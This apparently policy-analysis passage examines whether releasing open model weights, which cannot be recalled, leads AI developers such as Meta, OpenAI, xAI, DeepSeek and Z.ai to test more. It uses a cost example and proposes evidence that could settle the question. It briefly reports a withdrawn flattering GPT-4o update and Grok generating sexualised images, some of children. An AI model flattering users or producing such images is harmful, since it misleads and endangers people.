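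Meta rose in the safety index from sixth of eight companies in December 2025 to fourth of nine in July 2026. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Meta's grade has risen from D+ to C- for safety frameworks and from D- to D+ for information sharing. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, though the institute had added two indicators to that area. xAI, which kept its best models closed, fell from fourth to seventh over the same period.

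Meta's move to a closed model may have had little to do with its improved safety reporting. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta reorganised its AI labs after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. New managers might have wanted both a closed model and a better safety report. Meta also faced a new law, California's SB 53, which passed after the release of Llama 4 and requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a frontier model, whether or not they publish the weights.

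Meta may also have taken advantage of being able to correct a hosted model later. Its full safety report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, so outsiders couldn't examine it beforehand, although Meta says it ran extensive evaluations before deployment. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company ran only a targeted subset of the original tests on Muse Spark Contemplating, a later version with stronger reasoning, and kept the existing safeguards. That may be reasonable for a modest change to a model that Meta can switch off, but it would be riskier if anyone could download the weights.

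The retreat was also only partial. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta said it had given this model extra safety training and checked it against the thresholds in its risk framework (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). Muse Spark Open was weaker than a model Meta had introduced earlier that week, and Meta kept its most advanced technology closed (Sina, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, 2026).

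The extra training suggests that Meta, like OpenAI, took more precautions because it couldn't take the weights back after release. But other people can undo safety training, so a worst-case test like OpenAI's would be better evidence of how dangerous Muse Spark Open could become.

### When a permanent release leads to more testing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of releasing a model with a serious fault by five percentage points. The fault would cause $10 million of harm a month. On a hosted model, the developer would notice and repair it after two months, so the total harm would be $20 million and the test would prevent $1 million of harm on average. On an open-weight model, the harm would continue for two years, until people stopped using the model, so it would total $240 million and the test would prevent $12 million on average. A developer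 that had to pay for all the harm would run the test only for the open-weight model.

Developers rarely bear the full cost of the harm, however. If the open developer bore only a tenth of it, the test would save the company $1.2 million, which is less than the test costs, so the company would skip it. The test would be worth running only if the developer bore more than a sixth. Permanence therefore makes a developer more careful only if the developer expects to bear a large share of the harm or cares about the people who would.

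Some developers have released hosted models with faults that they fixed later. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 after users complained. xAI's fix was slower and less complete. The safety index cites researchers who found that the company's Grok model made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI restricted the feature on X in mid-January 2026, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. These cases fit the idea that being able to correct a model after release encourages hasty launches, but they don't prove it, because they don't show that either company would have tested more if it had been publishing weights.

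The practices of two Chinese developers also provide some support for the idea. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, and DeepSeek approves hosting a model and publishing its weights separately. A company that separates these decisions presumably sees publishing weights as riskier because it is permanent.

Many open developers have still published weights with little sign of testing. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The safety index found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3, though both companies may have run them privately. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. If the permanence of releasing weights were a strong motive for caution by itself, these companies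 should have been among the most careful in the index, but they are near the bottom.

OpenAI probably had more to lose than some other developers of open-weight models. It had a large business selling closed models, was subject to American courts, and had promised to apply its safety framework to gpt-oss. A scandal over a free model could have driven away paying customers. A developer with few customers in the countries where the harm occurs has less reason to worry about such a scandal.

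Legal liability could make up for some of this difference. AI Frontiers criticizes several American states for trying to hold frontier developers responsible for what other people do with their models or modified copies of them. A developer that expects to pay for more of the harm has a stronger reason to test before publishing. It may also decide not to publish at all, which the article warns against.

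The leading closed developers report more testing than the open-weight ones, even though closed developers can correct their models after release. The inability to recall released weights therefore seems to influence testing less than a company's beliefs, the laws it faces and what it stands to lose. The gpt-oss case suggests that this inability still matters for a company already inclined to test.

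### Evidence that could separate cause from selection

Researchers could learn more by comparing releases from the same company than by comparing companies. They would need to know how long the company tested each model, how much computing power and staff time it used, which faults it found, and whether it delayed the launch. If Meta or DeepSeek regularly spent longer testing models whose weights it planned to publish than equally capable models it planned only to host, that would be good evidence that developers take more care when they can't withdraw a model after release. Public safety reports wouldn't be enough, because a company might test both kinds of model equally but write about only one.

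Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed could have affected its testing of the model only if the decision came first. Meta might have closed the model for commercial reasons and then planned its tests, or it might have closed the model because early tests looked worrying. An auditor could confirm the order from dated internal records without publishing them.

A rule that forced some developers to stop publishing weights would provide even better evidence, as long as which developers it covered didn't depend on how careful they were. Suppose new Chinese export controls did this. If the affected developers then cut their testing from 20 days per model to 14, while developers that were already closed went from 25 days to 27, the best estimate would be that closing reduced testing by eight days. The affected developers cut six days, when they would otherwise probably have added two. The comparison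 would fail if the controls also required safety tests, which a government worried about dangerous models might well include.

Requiring the same records from open and closed developers would make these comparisons easier. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions on open weights, but suggests that governments could require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing centres and document why they decided to release the model.
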